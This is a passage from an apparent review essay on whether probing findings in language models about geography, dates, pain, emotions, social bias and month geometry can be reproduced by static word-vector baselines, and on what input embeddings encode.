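Using article rows instead of word averages closes 88 percent of the gap to Llama 2 for dates, 64 percent for latitude and 54 percent for longitude. With GloVe as the baseline, the figures are 93, 76 and 69 percent. A fixed vector can therefore hold most of what the probes read from Llama 2, provided that it belongs to one place or person and not to an ambiguous name.

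The article rows match Pythia's R² on coordinates, but their median error is twice as large. Pythia presumably places most names fairly well and a few very badly, and those few large errors lower R² a lot. Barenholtz notes that the comparison favours the article rows. Each row already belongs to the right entity, while a language model has to identify the entity from its name. The rows are also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

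### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same check to two claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported in 2026 that 25 open models represent pain along a particular direction. Their 200 main test sentences each describe a situation and end in "I feel:". Half describe pain, such as a cut finger, and the others describe fear, other negative situations, neutral events or harmless bodily sensations. They computed the pain direction by subtracting the average vector of the other sentences from the average vector of the painful ones and removing the strongest components of the other sentences' vectors.

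The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen painful sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen other sentence, so chance is 0.5. On held-out sentences, the language models score 0.91 to 1.00, averaged static vectors 0.85 to 0.88, and the best keyword method 0.73. The language models do clearly better than the static vectors in a harder comparison, between pain and intense positive experiences. All of the models separate the two, while the static vectors score only 0.66 to 0.71.

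Tagliabue and colleagues also asked whether the direction represents pain in particular or distress in general. The answer depends on the comparison sentences. The pain direction has an average cosine of 0.58 with the fear direction when measured against neutral sentences, but only 0.08 when measured against all the non-painful sentences, which include the frightening ones. Static vectors give nearly the same values, 0.54 to 0.61 and 0.03 to 0.13, so this pattern doesn't require a contextual model.

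In the original study of emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicate which emotion a character in a story feels. Their prompt for writing the stories banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so that the result would reflect concepts and not particular words. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with a similar prompt and a different model.

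Averaged static vectors separated one emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Choosing among all twelve gave the right answer for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 11 percent for always picking the most common emotion. Using only the static vector for each emotion's name, with no stories to learn from, gave the right answer for 28 to 33 percent. A story written without the word "grief" can still contain related words such as "funeral". On Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, leaving out every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

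The emotion results show that banning emotion words doesn't rule out an explanation based on word associations. They can't show how much better Claude does, because nobody ran Claude on the same stories.

### What the static baseline leaves open

Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models. The largest model in the experiments was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may differ from static vectors in more than coarse sorting. Averaging also discards word order, so the baseline probably understates what word associations can do. Barenholtz recommends comparing every probing result with static vectors and reporting both the kind and the size of any advantage a model has.

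The most important limit is that a probe only shows what information is present, while some of the original studies also changed the models' internal states. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama 2 whose activity follows a place's location or a work's date. They fixed one such neuron at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [artist] was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed. The paper shows nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison. Tagliabue et al. and Sofroniew et al. also report that adding their directions to a model's hidden states changes its behaviour. A static baseline has no behaviour to change, so it can't account for these results.

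These findings do not establish a full world model either. In *muddles about models*, Marcus accepts the findings on space and time but objects that correlations are not causal, semantic models. The neuron experiment partly answers this, since it shows that the model uses some of the information about dates. But a neuron that shifts the predicted decade could be part of a timeline or of a set of associations between works and eras. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, but say they do not show, that these representations are part of a more complete causal model.

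### What input embeddings already hold

If much of what a model encodes concerns word types, some of it may already be in the input embeddings. Alternatively, the embeddings may only identify tokens, and the layers above may supply all the meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, relate this second possibility to "meaning eliminativism", the view in the philosophy of language that words need no stored meaning.

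Researchers divided the 50,265 input embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 that mainly contained word pieces, symbols or a few specific words, and judged 67 to be clearly grouped by meaning. One of these 67 has "clothing", "clothes", "shirt", "attire" and "shoes" at its centre, and another has "split", "divided" and "separated". Other clusters reflect capital letters, parts of speech or endings such as "-ing".

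The labels depend on the researchers' judgement, so the paper also includes a statistical test based on published word ratings. The test compares the distribution of ratings in each cluster with that in random sets of words of the same size. In the cluster around "horrible" and "ridiculous", 79 percent of the rated words have a pleasantness score below 4, compared with 18 percent in the whole vocabulary. In total, 73 clusters differed from chance on at least one of five measures: 60 on concreteness, 36 on the age at which people learn a word, 27 on pleasantness, 9 on whether a word sounds or looks like its meaning, and 6 on how taboo it is.

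Grindrod and Grindrod doubt the result for sound and meaning, which may reflect word length. The concreteness result also calls for caution, because adverbs are generally less concrete than nouns, so a cluster based purely on grammar could pass that test. The pleasantness result is harder to explain by grammar. Together with the contents of the clusters, it is good evidence that the input embeddings encode meaning.

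Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found the same in much newer models. They compared the input embeddings of Gemma 3, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales such as kind–cruel. To find a scale's direction, they subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten pairs of opposites, scaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them. A word's position on the scale is its cosine with that direction. These positions correlate with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 show similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

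The 28 scales overlap, as they do in human ratings. Three dimensions capture 40 to 55 percent of the variation across them, compared with about 11 percent if the scales were unrelated. The strongest dimension runs from bad to good.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They moved a word's input embedding along one scale, rescaled it to its original length and asked the model about the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate winter with "kind" rather than "cruel". In general, the more closely the directions of two scales aligned, the more a change on one affected answers about the other. The model therefore uses the meaning in its input embeddings to answer.

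Current models store meaning in the input embedding table, but they may not have to. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) trained small models whose input vectors were made from pictures of each token's characters and stayed fixed during training. The training loss followed almost the same course as in an otherwise identical model with ordinary input embeddings. (The paper also compares the models on a multiple-choice exam, but both scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.) The fixed vectors still distinguish most tokens, so the first layers can learn to turn each one into a more meaningful representation. The experiment shows that a model can store knowledge about word types in its layers instead of the embedding table, but not that it can do without that knowledge.

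An input table therefore doesn't mark the boundary between knowledge about words and the use of context.

### Using a pooled table in place of its model

Whether tests on a pooled table describe its model depends on what they measure. Suppose a linear probe gives a · h + b for a hidden state h. Its average output over n occurrences of a word is

(1/n) Σ (a · h(s) + b) = a · v + b

where v is the pooled vector. The table therefore gives exactly the right answer to questions about the average of a linear measurement. But if a probe for gender gives +1 for "nurse" in half of its sentences and −1 in the rest, the pooled vector gives 0, and the word looks neutral although the model never treats it that way. Cosines are not linear, so for them even the average can be wrong.

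Bommasani and colleagues used pooled tables to study social bias, meaning associations between groups of people and words for professions or character traits. They looked at gender, religion (Christianity and Islam) and race (white, Hispanic and Asian). They report 3,542 measurements, one for each valid combination of model, layer, social attribute, definition of bias and word list.

The amount of bias varies greatly from layer to layer, and the definitions disagree about where it is highest. For religion in BERT-base, one measure rises from layer 2 to layer 8, a second falls and a third hardly changes. They disagree about models too. One measure takes the average cosine between the profession words and the words for each group. Another takes the difference between a profession's cosine with the average male word and its cosine with the average female word, ignoring the sign. These are the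 results for gender and professions:

| Table | Average cosine with gendered words | Difference between cosines |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.240 | 0.075 |
| GloVe | 0.196 | 0.074 |
| Pooled BERT-base | 0.319 | 0.031 |
| Pooled XLNet, 12 layers | 0.337 | 0.061 |
| Pooled GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.646 | 0.018 |
| Pooled RoBERTa, 12 layers | 0.855 | 0.008 |

RoBERTa is the most biased model in this table by the first measure and the least biased by the second. Anisotropy probably explains much of this. Suppose a profession has a cosine of 0.30 with male words and 0.20 with female words, and all vectors have length 1. Adding the same perpendicular component, with a squared length of 9, to every vector changes the cosines to 0.93 and 0.92. The average cosine rises from 0.25 to 0.925 and the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.01, although nothing about gender has changed. The layers of BERT-base also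 fit this explanation. Measured by the average cosine, gender bias peaks in the next-to-last layer, which Ethayarajh found to be more anisotropic than the last.

Bommasani and colleagues did not centre or rescale the vectors, so these scores can't show which model is more biased. They warn that a low score under one definition doesn't make a table unbiased. They also found quite different patterns in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, which had the same training data, and infer that bias depends on more than the data. Since anisotropy also differs between models, that inference would need to be checked with centred or rescaled vectors.

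It is unclear whether a table of static vectors, made by pooling each word's contextual vectors, is a reliable proxy for the model that produced them. For bias in particular, the table at best records average associations. It can't show whether the model will treat two people differently in a given sentence, because that depends on how the model's layers use those associations.

### Richer word statistics or something new in kind

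On one view, contextual models contain the same sort of information as GloVe, but learn it from more text and make finer distinctions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise version of this view. In several language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. Karkada and colleagues derive this circle from word counts, so it need not reflect an internal calendar.

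Their starting point is that how often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February go together about as strongly as November and December do. In a table of pointwise mutual information between months, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are waves, and a static embedding that reproduces it gives month t the coordinates

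(r₁ cos(2πt/12), r₁ sin(2πt/12), r₂ cos(4πt/12), r₂ sin(4πt/12), ...)

The first two coordinates of the month vectors trace a circle. They are the largest because the association between months weakens smoothly with distance. By the same reasoning, vectors for historical years should form a curved line, and vectors for US states should vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found these patterns in static vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2.

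The months still form a circle in the static vectors even when all information about which months occur together is erased. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so a month's associations with them are enough to determine its position on the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to musical chords and celestial objects.

As Karkada and colleagues acknowledge, the theory covers only knowledge about word types. The month "May" shows what this leaves out. Because "May" is also a verb, its static vector is so distorted that they excluded it when they computed the circle of months. In Gemma 2, which received the prompt "The month of the year is May", the vector fits the circle, and the fit improves from layer to layer. Simple counts can supply the circle itself, but placing this "May" on it requires interpreting the word in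 context.

The opposing view is that contextual models can build structures that no fixed table contains. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a false rule, such as a week that runs in the order Wednesday, Monday and so on. For each day, they averaged the hidden state at the end of many prompts about that day. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the distances separating the seven averages and the distances around a circle with the days in a given order. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the correlation was 0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the real one. A rule that arranged the days in a hierarchy produced vectors grouped by level instead of in a circle.

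The model also used the new order. When David and Fomin replaced one day's hidden state with another's, the answer changed to the day that follows the replacement day under the imposed rule. Averaged word vectors can't represent such a rule because they ignore word order.

But this doesn't mean the word's own vector has changed. At the token for the day, the hidden states still reflected the real order, and the imposed one appeared only towards the end of the sentence. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the new arrangement from nothing or rearranges a stored one. Their averages are also a kind of pooled vector, and they keep the imposed order because every prompt in the pool specifies it.

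In other experiments, context changed the vectors less readily. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught models an arrangement of words through long lists of examples instead of a stated rule. With enough examples, the vectors suddenly reorganised to match, but for weekdays the usual order remained dominant. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't use arrangements learned this way flexibly.

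Barenholtz asks for tests in which the property in question conflicts with a word's usual associations, and the false week is one such test. Its outcome depends on the model. The imposed order dominated in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, but the real order dominated in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 didn't form the imposed order at all. Barenholtz's largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the best evidence for each view comes from models of different sizes.
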